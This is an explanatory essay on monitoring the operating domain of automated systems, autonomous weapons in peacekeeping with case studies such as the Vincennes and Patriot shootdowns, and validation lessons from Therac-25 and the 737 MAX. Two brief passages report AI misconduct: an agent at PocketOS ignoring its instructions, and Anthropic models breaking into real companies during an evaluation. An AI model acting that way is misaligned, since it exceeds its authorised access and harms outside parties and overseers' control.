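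The simplest checks compare a reading with a written limit. A car can look up its position on a map of approved roads, and a drone can compare the wind with its maximum. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that act before the vehicle reaches a limit, for example by restricting what the vehicle does. Larwood and colleagues similarly suggest a safety margin around the expected conditions, though they warn that a system may have difficulty detecting when it is near the limits of those conditions.

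Engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out in a discussion of systems that help aircraft land by camera. Software can test whether an input looks unfamiliar instead of relying on written limits. It reduces each camera image to a list of numbers, measures how far that list is from those of the training images, and raises an alarm if the distance is unusually large.

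The two kinds of check can give different results. An approach in clear daylight may satisfy every written condition even though the runway looks unlike any in the training images. A harmless smear on the lens, on the other hand, can make an image look strange.

Neither kind of check is likely to catch a change of task or rules. A brain scan looks the same whether a doctor uses the system to prioritise patients or to diagnose them. Patients unlike those the system was intended for can also have records that look familiar. *EvoEye* (2026) also argues that many monitors cover too little of the driving software they check, because dangerous behaviour can arise from the way its parts interact. The paper's method monitors several parts at once and searches for situations that the current monitor misses, which engineers can then use to improve the monitor.

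How often a monitor fails to detect that a system has left its intended domain depends on the condition involved and on where engineers set the threshold, so a single detection rate would be misleading. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* proposes tracking specific failures in trucks while they are in service, such as how often they fail to recognise snowfall. ISO's standard for specifying a domain does not cover how to monitor it.

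Even an imperfect monitor could help a great deal. In the earlier example, a monitor that caught 90% of outside uses and stopped the system safely each time would reduce the failures in a million uses from about 50 to 14. One that caught half would reduce them to about 30. But if the 90% monitor also stopped 5% of ordinary uses, it would make 49,000 needless stops and only 18,000 justified ones, and the deployer would be tempted to make it less sensitive. The calculation also assumes that the outside uses the monitor misses are no more dangerous than the ones it catches. They could well be more dangerous, because an input similar enough to ordinary ones to escape the monitor may also look ordinary to the operator.

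### AI without a narrow purpose

A general-purpose language model has no equivalent of a drone's wind limit. People use the same model to write letters, repair software and ask about chest pain, and its developer cannot list every task in advance. The model can also answer as fluently on tasks it does badly as on tasks it does well, so a user may not be able to tell from the output when they have moved from one to the other.

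Developers try to set some boundaries through their usage terms, which typically forbid certain uses and attach conditions to others, such as requiring a qualified person to review medical or legal advice. But much of what they forbid is malicious use, and any task they do not mention is permitted by default. The fact that a task is permitted does not mean anyone has shown that the model can do it.

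Deployers can set narrower limits. An airline might instruct its chatbot to discuss only bookings and pass other questions to staff, and give it access only to the booking system. The access limit is more dependable than the instructions, because a model can fail to follow instructions, as the agent at PocketOS did. But access limits do not restrict what the chatbot says. A customer can still ask whether it is safe to fly after an operation, and the chatbot can give a bad answer without access to any other system.

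A company that deploys a general model can define a separate domain for each use instead of one for everything the model can do. Limiting the whole model to tested tasks would remove much of its value, since customers pay for a model that can handle requests nobody anticipated. SAE International faced a similar problem with cars, because one driving system can offer both motorway assistance and automated parking. It assigns a level and a domain to each feature instead of to the whole car. The airline could likewise let its model draft replies on any subject for staff to check, but let it issue refunds unsupervised only for cancelled flights and below a fixed amount.

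The airline would then have something to test. It could also read a random sample of conversations to estimate how often customers take the chatbot outside its domain. If the chatbot failed 200 times as often outside the domain as inside, as in the earlier example, the airline would need to read about 600 conversations and find none outside the domain to be 95% confident that outside use caused less than half of the failures.

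## War-fighting machines in peacekeeping

An army that moves an air-defence battery or an armed drone from a war to a peacekeeping mission takes it outside its intended domain, because the rules for using force change. This is true even if the weather, the terrain and the weapon stay the same. The weapon's sensors cannot detect the change in rules, so it may fire at someone it should not, even when every part works as its makers intended.

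An autonomous weapon, once a person activates it, selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Peacekeepers are soldiers and police, usually under a UN mandate, who work with the consent of the main parties to the conflict and use force only to defend themselves or their mandate.

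The best-documented accidents involved warships and missile batteries in or near a war, and people took part in the decision to fire. These accidents are analogues, since none is a confirmed use of an autonomous weapon by peacekeepers. UN missions have flown unarmed surveillance drones since 2013, but it is hard to establish whether peacekeepers have ever used an autonomous weapon. According to Anews, public information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

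### How peacekeeping differs from war

In a battle, a large share of the vehicles and aircraft a weapon detects may belong to the enemy. A patrol between two villages under a ceasefire may meet a thousand people, of whom at most one intends to attack it.

Soldiers at war may attack enemy fighters because of who they are, even if they are asleep, which lawyers call status-based targeting. Peacekeepers normally have no enemy in that sense, so they may use force only in response to conduct, such as aiming a weapon or driving at a checkpoint without slowing down. Conduct is harder for a machine to judge, because status often has a visible sign, such as a type of tank, while the meaning of an action depends on context. A man with a rifle on a country road could be a fighter breaking the ceasefire, a policeman or a farmer guarding his cattle.

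Peacekeepers are also allowed less force than an army at war. An army has to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, but it can generally kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. Peacekeepers and police have to try warnings, roadblocks or arrest first where they can, and a battery that has only missiles cannot do any of these.

In peacekeeping, more of the people and vehicles nearby are harmless than in war, and they are more varied, including market traders, aid convoys, airliners, and troops from other countries whose equipment may be new to the weapon. The former enemies are usually there too, and their tanks look the same as they did during the war.

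Finally, a peacekeeping force depends on the cooperation of the people it patrols among, whereas an army at war can count a destroyed vehicle as progress towards winning. One wrongful killing could lose the peacekeepers more cooperation than many uneventful patrols had gained.

The line between peacekeeping and war-fighting is not always clear. Some UN missions have had orders to fight armed groups, and the law of war applies to peacekeepers who become parties to a conflict. Armies at war often adopt rules stricter than the law requires. An army choosing a weapon therefore needs to look at the rules it will operate under, whatever the mission is called. Planners have long imagined robots doing both peacekeeping and combat work. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Navy, lists guarding borders and controlling crowds alongside fighting on the infantry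 front line.

### Settings that assume a war

A weapon compares whatever it detects with its threat library, a stored set of descriptions such as speeds, flight paths, radar signals and shapes. In a war, designers have good reason to make these descriptions broad, because a missile that matches none of them could destroy the unit, but broad descriptions also match more harmless things. A library of enemy equipment is also of limited use to peacekeepers, who need to recognise hostile behaviour.

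The default mode determines how a system treats an unidentified contact and what it does if the operator does nothing. In wartime, crews may treat an unknown aircraft as hostile until somebody finds evidence that it is not, but peacekeepers need the opposite default. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which wait for approval, from supervised ones, which continue unless a person intervenes, and fully autonomous ones, which nobody can stop in time. A supervised weapon will therefore continue even if the operator fails to intervene only because she is busy with something else.

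The third setting is the time allowed before firing. A ship may have less than a minute to respond to a sea-skimming missile, so designers make the response quick and instructors train crews to act at once. But waiting is often the easiest way to identify a contact, because a lost driver will turn round and an airliner will keep climbing. Peacekeepers often have time to wait, but they can't use it if the weapon or the drill doesn't allow for it.

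Speed also affects how much harm follows a first mistake. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system could do before anyone corrects it, which depends on its task, its surroundings and the delay before correction. A supervised weapon that fires every ten seconds will fire about four more times if its operator takes 40 seconds to realise something is wrong and stop it.

An army can change all three settings, but only if someone knows what they are and thinks to check them. The wind display in Melbourne did not help the crew because they did not know it existed.

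Whether a shot counts as an error also depends on the mission. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the Pentagon's 2012 definition of an "unintended engagement", which includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The rules of engagement are usually stricter in peacekeeping, so damage that is permitted in combat could count as an unintended engagement on a peacekeeping mission.

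### When few contacts are hostile

Suppose a weapon's software correctly labels 99% of hostile contacts and 99% of harmless ones. If h is the share of contacts that are hostile, the probability that a contact labelled hostile really is hostile is

P = 0.99h / [0.99h + 0.01(1 − h)]

For 100,000 contacts, this gives:

| Share hostile | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
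| 1 in 2 | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |

The software is identical in every row. In a test where half the contacts were hostile, 99% of its alarms would be correct, but that figure would be very misleading on a peacekeeping patrol. Operators learn to ignore an industrial fault alarm with these error rates. On the patrol, a weapon that fired at every alarm would attack about ten harmless contacts for every hostile one.

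For 99% of alarms to be correct again when one contact in 1,000 is hostile, the maker would have to cut the false alarm rate from one in 100 to about one in 100,000. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, the maker would have to test the system on about 300,000 harmless contacts without a false alarm.

A second check is easier to arrange. If it is independent of the first and equally accurate, it will confirm 98 of the 99 correct alarms and 10 of the 999 false ones, which raises the share of alarms that are correct from 9% to about 91%. Two programs that use the same radar picture are not independent, and neither are two people if the second has already heard the first person's answer.

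How certain a commander should be before firing depends on how bad each mistake would be, so a setting that looks reckless in peacekeeping can be reasonable in war. A peacekeeping commander who considers killing a harmless person ten times as bad as letting an attacker through should hold fire unless the probability of an attack is above 10/11, or about 91%. Even two independent checks would only just bring him to that point. In war, a ship whose only defence is to fire might face either a missile that would kill 300 sailors or a friendly jet with a crew of two. A captain who counted only lives would fire if he thought there was more than about a 0.7% chance that it was a missile.

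Soldiers do not point a weapon at everyone they meet, so this calculation may understate how often the alarms are right. If a patrol first picks out the people who seem suspicious, many more than one in 1,000 of them may be hostile. This helps only if the soldiers notice something the software does not. If both react to a rifle, for example, the software adds little to the soldiers' suspicion.

### USS *Vincennes*

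On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai. All 290 people on board died, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The ship was part of an operation in the Persian Gulf to protect American-flagged tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. Its Aegis system combined radars, computers and displays to track many aircraft at once, but the crew had to decide what kind of aircraft they were.

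The crew of the *Vincennes* had reasons to expect an attack, although civil air corridors covered more than half of the Gulf, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Iranian fighters had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners also used, and intelligence had warned of an attack around 4 July. Rules revised after an earlier attack on the frigate *Stark* made clear that captains did not have to wait to be fired on. When the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, the *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats.

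The crew first labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile". A crewman then queried it electronically, received a military code and announced that it was an F-14 fighter. His query was fixed on the area around the airport and did not follow the aircraft as it moved, so the code may have come from another aircraft. One officer suggested that the contact might be an airliner, but nobody else in the ship's combat centre questioned the F-14 label.

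Then, in the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, a crewman reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. It was climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. Three others supported the report, though investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. The system's recorded data were accurate, and the investigators never satisfactorily explained the misreading.

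Later analysts have suggested that the crewman looked up the wrong aircraft's altitude because the airliner's track number, the label a ship's computer gives to each contact, had changed. The number changed when the computers of two ships merged their records of the airliner, and the old number went to another aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who then asked for the altitude under the old number would have received that of the descending aircraft. This explanation fits the evidence well, but does not prove what the crewman looked at.

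Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation and found no culpable conduct by anyone aboard. He held Iran principally responsible for starting the fight with the gunboats and letting an airliner fly into it. He wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed", but he wanted better displays, including one that showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crowe was already involved in the case, because he had told the public soon after the shootdown that the aircraft was diving and outside its corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the investigation found it climbing and inside the corridor.

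Crowe also argued that the F-14 label was not a critical error. Without it, he wrote, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have acted the same way. If he was right, the default looks worse, because an unidentified aircraft was in nearly as much danger as an identified enemy.

Crowe listed the facts that the captain could not dismiss: the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship, gave off no signals that clearly identified it and did not answer warnings. An airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai could easily fit all of these facts. They make an attack more likely only to the extent that they are more common among attacking aircraft than among airliners. Crowe's best reply is that the captain had less than five minutes to decide while fighting other boats.

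### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen.

A British board of inquiry examined the first case. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been limited to the threat from Iraq. The aircraft's electronic identification was probably not working. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path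 changed.

A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. Both would have made sense under a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired at most a few dozen ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties. If each of 40,000 sorties had a one in 20,000 chance of being shot down by a Patriot, as the Tornado was, there would be two such accidents on average. A designer who tested the system against missiles might never see the error.

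The Patriot cases show that friendly contacts can far outnumber hostile ones even in a war, and that a threat library and drill designed for a different war can be enough to kill people. Because the cases happened in a war, they do not show what a battery would do on a peacekeeping mission.

### USS *Gettysburg* and a laser on the border

The most recent friendly-fire accident with a detailed public inquiry seems to be the one involving the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, it fired at two American F/A-18s returning to an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles. The two airmen in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

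The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a long series of problems. The system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones had failed repeatedly during the deployment. The people on watch did not know it was not working, so when the ship received no friendly signal from a jet, they could not tell that the fault was in their own ship. The data link that shares aircraft positions was also unreliable. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having equipment trouble. The crew either did not hear or ignored calls to cease fire.

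Several of these failures removed information about the same friendly aircraft at the same time, so they were not independent. The cruiser's crew also had little practice with the carrier's group they were protecting, having operated with it on only seven of the 45 days before the accident. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training as a contributing cause, along with a "lack of forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge the error strongly enough. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that the investigation into the accident found it entirely avoidable.

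The investigators judged the captain more harshly than Crowe had judged the captain of the *Vincennes*. Crowe had asked what a captain could reasonably conclude from the reports he received, while the investigators considered all the information available to the captain. They accepted that he had a poor picture of the situation and that some of the causes were beyond his control, but called his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and found that the identification problem affected other ships too.

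In a smaller accident, in a setting closer to policing, the US military used a laser in February 2026 to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone near the Mexican border in Texas that turned out to belong to the American border agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). Nobody was hurt. CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas* adds that the agency had not told the Pentagon its drone would be there, and that the same laser system had recently targeted a party balloon that its users mistook for a smuggling cartel's drone. It is unclear how much of the laser's operation was automatic, so the case mainly illustrates how many harmless objects fly over a border in peacetime.

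The military defends the laser. Officials said in September that it had shot down 11 drones in less than two weeks and that drone activity at the border had fallen by 75%, as CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* reports. A drop in smugglers' drone flights would be a success, but the number of drones shot down is a poor measure of it, because shooting down the border agency's own drone would also have raised the count.

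### Could machines make fewer mistakes?

People also shoot down friendly aircraft with little help from automation. In March 2026, during the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E jets, whose six crew members all ejected safely. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service lists the losses as friendly fire. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* cites Wall Street Journal sources who say a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot misidentified all three jets. Iranian drones were attacking at the time, and Kuwaiti forces had declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar.

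Lin and colleagues argue that robots could do better than soldiers because robots do not get tired, panic or want revenge. The researchers ask only that a robot break the laws of war and the rules of engagement less often than people do, which they consider a low standard. The *Vincennes* case offers some support, because the ship's sensors correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing but a crewman reported it wrongly. Software that checked his report against the radar might have prevented the attack.

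The captain of the *Vincennes* fired partly to save his crew. An unmanned vehicle on patrol has no crew to protect, so it could wait until somebody shot at it, and the worst result would be the loss of the vehicle. This is perhaps the best argument for using such machines in peacekeeping, but it does not apply to a machine that guards people, because they could die while it waited.

A robot that obeys the laws of war perfectly could still kill someone whom peacekeepers should have arrested. It would need to obey the stricter rules of peacekeeping, which depend more on judging conduct. Scharre adds that identical weapons can all fail in the same way. A wrong setting could affect every checkpoint that uses the same machine, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot one innocent driver at one checkpoint. He accepts that automation can outperform people in normal conditions, but prefers to pair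 it with a person who can notice when conditions are no longer normal. That person must be able to disagree with the machine, which automation bias makes harder.

### Limits, approvals and prohibition

The least restrictive remedy is to limit a weapon's targets and where and when it may fire. Scharre thought in 2016 that armies could probably use autonomous weapons lawfully against military vehicles in places without civilians, such as under the sea, if they restricted the weapons enough in space and time. Peacekeepers work mostly in places full of civilians, but limiting the types of target can still help them. If a weapon protects a base by shooting only at incoming mortar shells, most objects that match its target description are hostile, and nobody is inside them. The limit raises the share of hostile contacts without improving the software. The weapon could still hit an aircraft beyond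 the shell, so it would also need limits on the direction of its fire.

Another remedy is to require separate approval for each new use. An army would then have to review a weapon before sending it to a peacekeeping mission, even if it had worked for years in war and nobody had altered it. Reviewers could ask who wrote the threat library, what happens to unidentified contacts and how many harmless contacts were included in its tests. The main objection is delay, since a commander whose base is under attack may reasonably prefer an unreviewed weapon to none. Officials could also approve a new use without testing anything.

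Some want to prohibit these weapons outside armed conflict. In 2013, Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots until countries had agreed on rules. In a 2016 report on the policing of assemblies, he and Maina Kiai, another UN expert, recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control. Human rights law allows police to kill intentionally only when they cannot otherwise protect life, and supporters of a ban argue that a person has to make that judgment about each individual.

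Such a ban would be simple to explain and would rule out the worst mismatch between a weapon and its mission. Depending on its wording, it could also prohibit the defence against mortar shells. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots avoid this problem by proposing to ban only systems that target people or are unpredictable or uncontrollable, and to restrict the rest.

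### American policy

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It sets requirements but "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", an official told Breaking Defense. Senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and a substantial change in a weapon's intended mission or surroundings can require another review. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack are largely exempt from these reviews, even though the *Vincennes* and Patriot accidents both involved defensive systems.

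The directive also makes commanders and operators responsible for using these weapons with appropriate care and for following the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Peacekeeping rules would therefore bind an American operator, but she could hardly follow them if nobody had told her that the weapon's settings assumed a war.

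On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. The 2023 text stands until the Pentagon replaces it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that the update should tighten the definitions because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

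The Pentagon had already revised its guidance on choosing targets in April. The new text foresees systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous ones, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a person is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Speed is a much weaker reason for autonomy on a patrol that can wait than on a ship under missile attack, so an army that adopts such systems for war would need a separate reason to take them on a peacekeeping mission.

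### The UN talks of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They still have not agreed on a definition, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes. A group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, but not on whether the rules should be binding.

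The conference did not settle that either. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that countries gave the experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate one, although 163 states had supported such a mandate in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

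Around 100 countries at the conference wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Even binding rules might do little for peacekeeping, because the convention applies to armed conflicts and does not cover riots or isolated acts of violence. The rules could leave out police operations and peacekeeping missions that are not taking part in a conflict.

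## Deployment before adequate validation

Validation means gathering evidence of how a system behaves in its intended setting before people depend on it. A weapon's record in war, for example, gives an army little evidence of how it will behave on a peacekeeping mission. A hospital buying a warning system and an airline buying a new type of aircraft have the same problem. When a deployer skips part of validation, faults that tests might have found stay in the system, and people expect the operator to catch them.

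Operators are badly placed to catch failures that testing missed. They usually don't know which tests the maker left out, so they don't know what to watch for, and Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" explains why people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 was responsible for catching such failures.

### What validation has to show

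A system can meet its specification perfectly and still be unsafe. The A320's autopilot did what its designers specified when it descended at 3,300 feet a minute. Validation has to show that the system does its job in the conditions where people will use it, with the people who will use it, and in the version they will receive. Evidence can fall short in each respect:

- Nobody tested the system in realistic conditions. A maker tries out a delivery robot in a car park and sells it for use on crowded pavements.
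- Nobody tested it with its real users. Engineers who built an infusion pump find it easy to program, but a tired nurse on a night shift may not.
- Somebody changed it after the tests. A company updates the model behind its chatbot and relies on results from the old one.

People also need to check the test itself. Anthropic's models broke into real companies during an evaluation because nobody had confirmed that the test network was closed.

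### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials that a system failing at rate p would have had no more than a 1 − C chance of a clean record. When p is small, this gives

n = −ln(1 − C)/p

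To show with 95% confidence that a system fails at a rate below p, a tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. After 300 such trials, she can claim only that the system fails less than once in 100. An automated office assistant with that record could still get nearly one request a day wrong for someone who sends it 100 a day.

The formula applies only to tests with no failures. Supporting the same claim takes about 474 runs if the test plan allows one failure and about 630 if it allows two.

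Testing for rare disasters takes an enormous amount of driving. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time |
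|---|---:|---:|
| Death rate no higher than human drivers', if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate to within 20% of the true figure | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Death rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 500 years |

The software would also have to stay the same throughout.

Peter Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are much more common, so about a million miles of driving would be enough, or 10,000 miles each for 100 cars. He pointed out that seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from killing anyone. This shortcut is sensible if the share of crashes that kill people stays the same, but that share could change. A driverless car might crash less often than a person and still be more likely to hit something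 at full speed because it had not recognised the object.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, that the system does not change, and that testers notice every failure. Running the same easy request 300 times is closer to one trial than to 300. If testers notice only one failure in ten, 300 apparently clean runs support a claim that the failure rate is below 10%, rather than below 1%. The clean records of the drivers and chatbot users were weak evidence for the same reasons, but a maker can run many more trials than they can.

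### Getting by with fewer trials

Simulation lets a company test dangerous situations cheaply and as often as it likes. If a child runs into the road 1,000 times as often in the simulator as in real traffic, each simulated mile provides as much evidence about that event as 1,000 real ones. This is true only if the simulated child and sensors behave like real ones. A company also cannot use the simulator to learn about hazards that its builders did not think of.

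A company can also release a system in stages, starting with a few users. After 3,000 uses without a failure, it can claim a failure rate below one in 1,000. But if the true rate is only just below that, the company can expect about 30 failures in the next 30,000 uses. If it stops at the first failure, it will typically stop after about 1,000 of those uses. Most of the protection therefore comes from noticing failures and stopping, so a small first stage does little good if nobody monitors the system.

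Incident monitoring continues validation after full release, but it depends on people recognising and reporting failures. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, along with regulations that officials revise as evidence comes in. They do not expect these methods to remove the uncertainty about the safety of autonomous cars before the public starts using them.

### Therac-25: the missing interlocks

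The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. It could send a weak electron beam, spread by magnets, directly into the patient, or use a much stronger beam to produce X-rays. The strong beam was extremely dangerous if the machine fired it while its parts were positioned for electron treatment.

Radiation therapy machines built before the Therac-25 had hardware interlocks, physical devices that stop the beam when a part is in the wrong place. The manufacturer, AECL, removed them from the Therac-25 and relied on the computer to detect danger, according to Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015). The machine went into service in 1983 and treated thousands of patients without trouble. Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) describes how, between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six people, some of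 whom died. Only 11 machines were in use, according to Feitelson's lecture slides on the article, which share its title.

In March 1986, a radiation therapy operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the entry within seconds, but the computer did not register the change because it was still setting the magnets, which took about eight seconds. Her screen showed the right treatment, but the machine used the strong beam meant for X-rays. It then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. Operators saw such messages often, so she pressed the key to continue, and the patient received a second overdose. He died five months later.

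According to *The Worst Computer Bugs in History*, an article on the blog of the software company SmartBear, the hospital's physicist eventually reproduced the fault by entering data very quickly. The article also states that the previous model, the Therac-20, had the same fault, but hardware interlocks had prevented it from hurting anyone. The Therac-20's safety record was therefore evidence about the software and the interlocks together, and it no longer applied once AECL removed the interlocks.

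Two years of safe use of the Therac-25 itself were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. By the formula, a hypothetical 3,000 treatments without an overdose would support an overdose rate below one in 1,000 if the treatments were independent trials. But the fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly, and operators become faster with practice, so the early treatments presumably tested the machine mainly with operators too slow to trigger it.

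Another fault was just as hard to find. According to slides from UT Austin, a counter in the software returned to zero every 256th time it advanced, and the program skipped a safety check whenever the counter was at zero. An operator who pressed the "set" button at that moment could turn on the beam with the machine in the wrong position. A tester who put the machine in the wrong position and pressed the button at random moments would have needed about 770 attempts for a 95% chance of finding the fault.

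AECL also had difficulty learning from the accidents. In September 1985, it modified the machine in Yakima, Washington, in response to an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. In December, a patient in Yakima developed a striped red burn on her hip, but the hospital continued her treatment. Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged a malfunction until people understood the later accidents. Because few machines were in use, each missed report was a large part of the available evidence.

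Operators contributed to some of the Therac-25 overdoses, but the main causes were the software and the manufacturer's engineering practices, according to an abstract of Leveson and Turner's article. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, which limits what historians know about how AECL developed the software. Relying on software for safety, the design choice that made the faults deadly, is still common. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

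### Boeing 737 MAX: an assumption about pilots

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a wrong reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly when there was no need to.

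According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the stabiliser's movement, counteract it and follow an existing procedure, which included cutting power to the stabiliser's motor with two switches. Federal guidance allowed assumptions of this kind.

Boeing tested the failure with pilots in a simulator. Its engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have, but they did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this. In real flights, the same faulty reading also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so airline crews had to diagnose several problems at once instead of the single one given to the simulator pilots.

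Based on these assumptions, Boeing classified the failure as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determines how strict the equipment's safety requirements are, so an optimistic assumption about pilots also reduced the evidence that Boeing needed about MCAS.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew ran into the fault on a flight to Jakarta. They landed safely because a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told them to use the switches, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next day, another crew in the same aircraft countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

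In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew seem to have used the switches that cut power to the stabiliser, as pilots had been told to do after the first crash. But the stabiliser was already forcing the nose down so strongly that they had to keep pulling back on the controls to stay level. The flight data suggest that power to the stabiliser later came back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

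The three crews faced the same failure, and each responded differently. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, pointed to a gap between what Boeing and the regulator had expected of pilots and what the crews in the two crashes did.

The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to the failure in a simulator and considered the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration about the test. Boeing later concluded that pilots could respond within four seconds, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. An airline crew taken by surprise may need even longer than the test pilot did, because test pilots know that something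 is about to go wrong.

Boeing also made MCAS more powerful and active in more conditions during development. Aviation Week reports that the company did not repeat its safety assessments. The NTSB mentions that pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator after a 2016 change and that the hazard classification stayed the same. Both accounts could be true if Boeing repeated the simulator check but not the full analysis.

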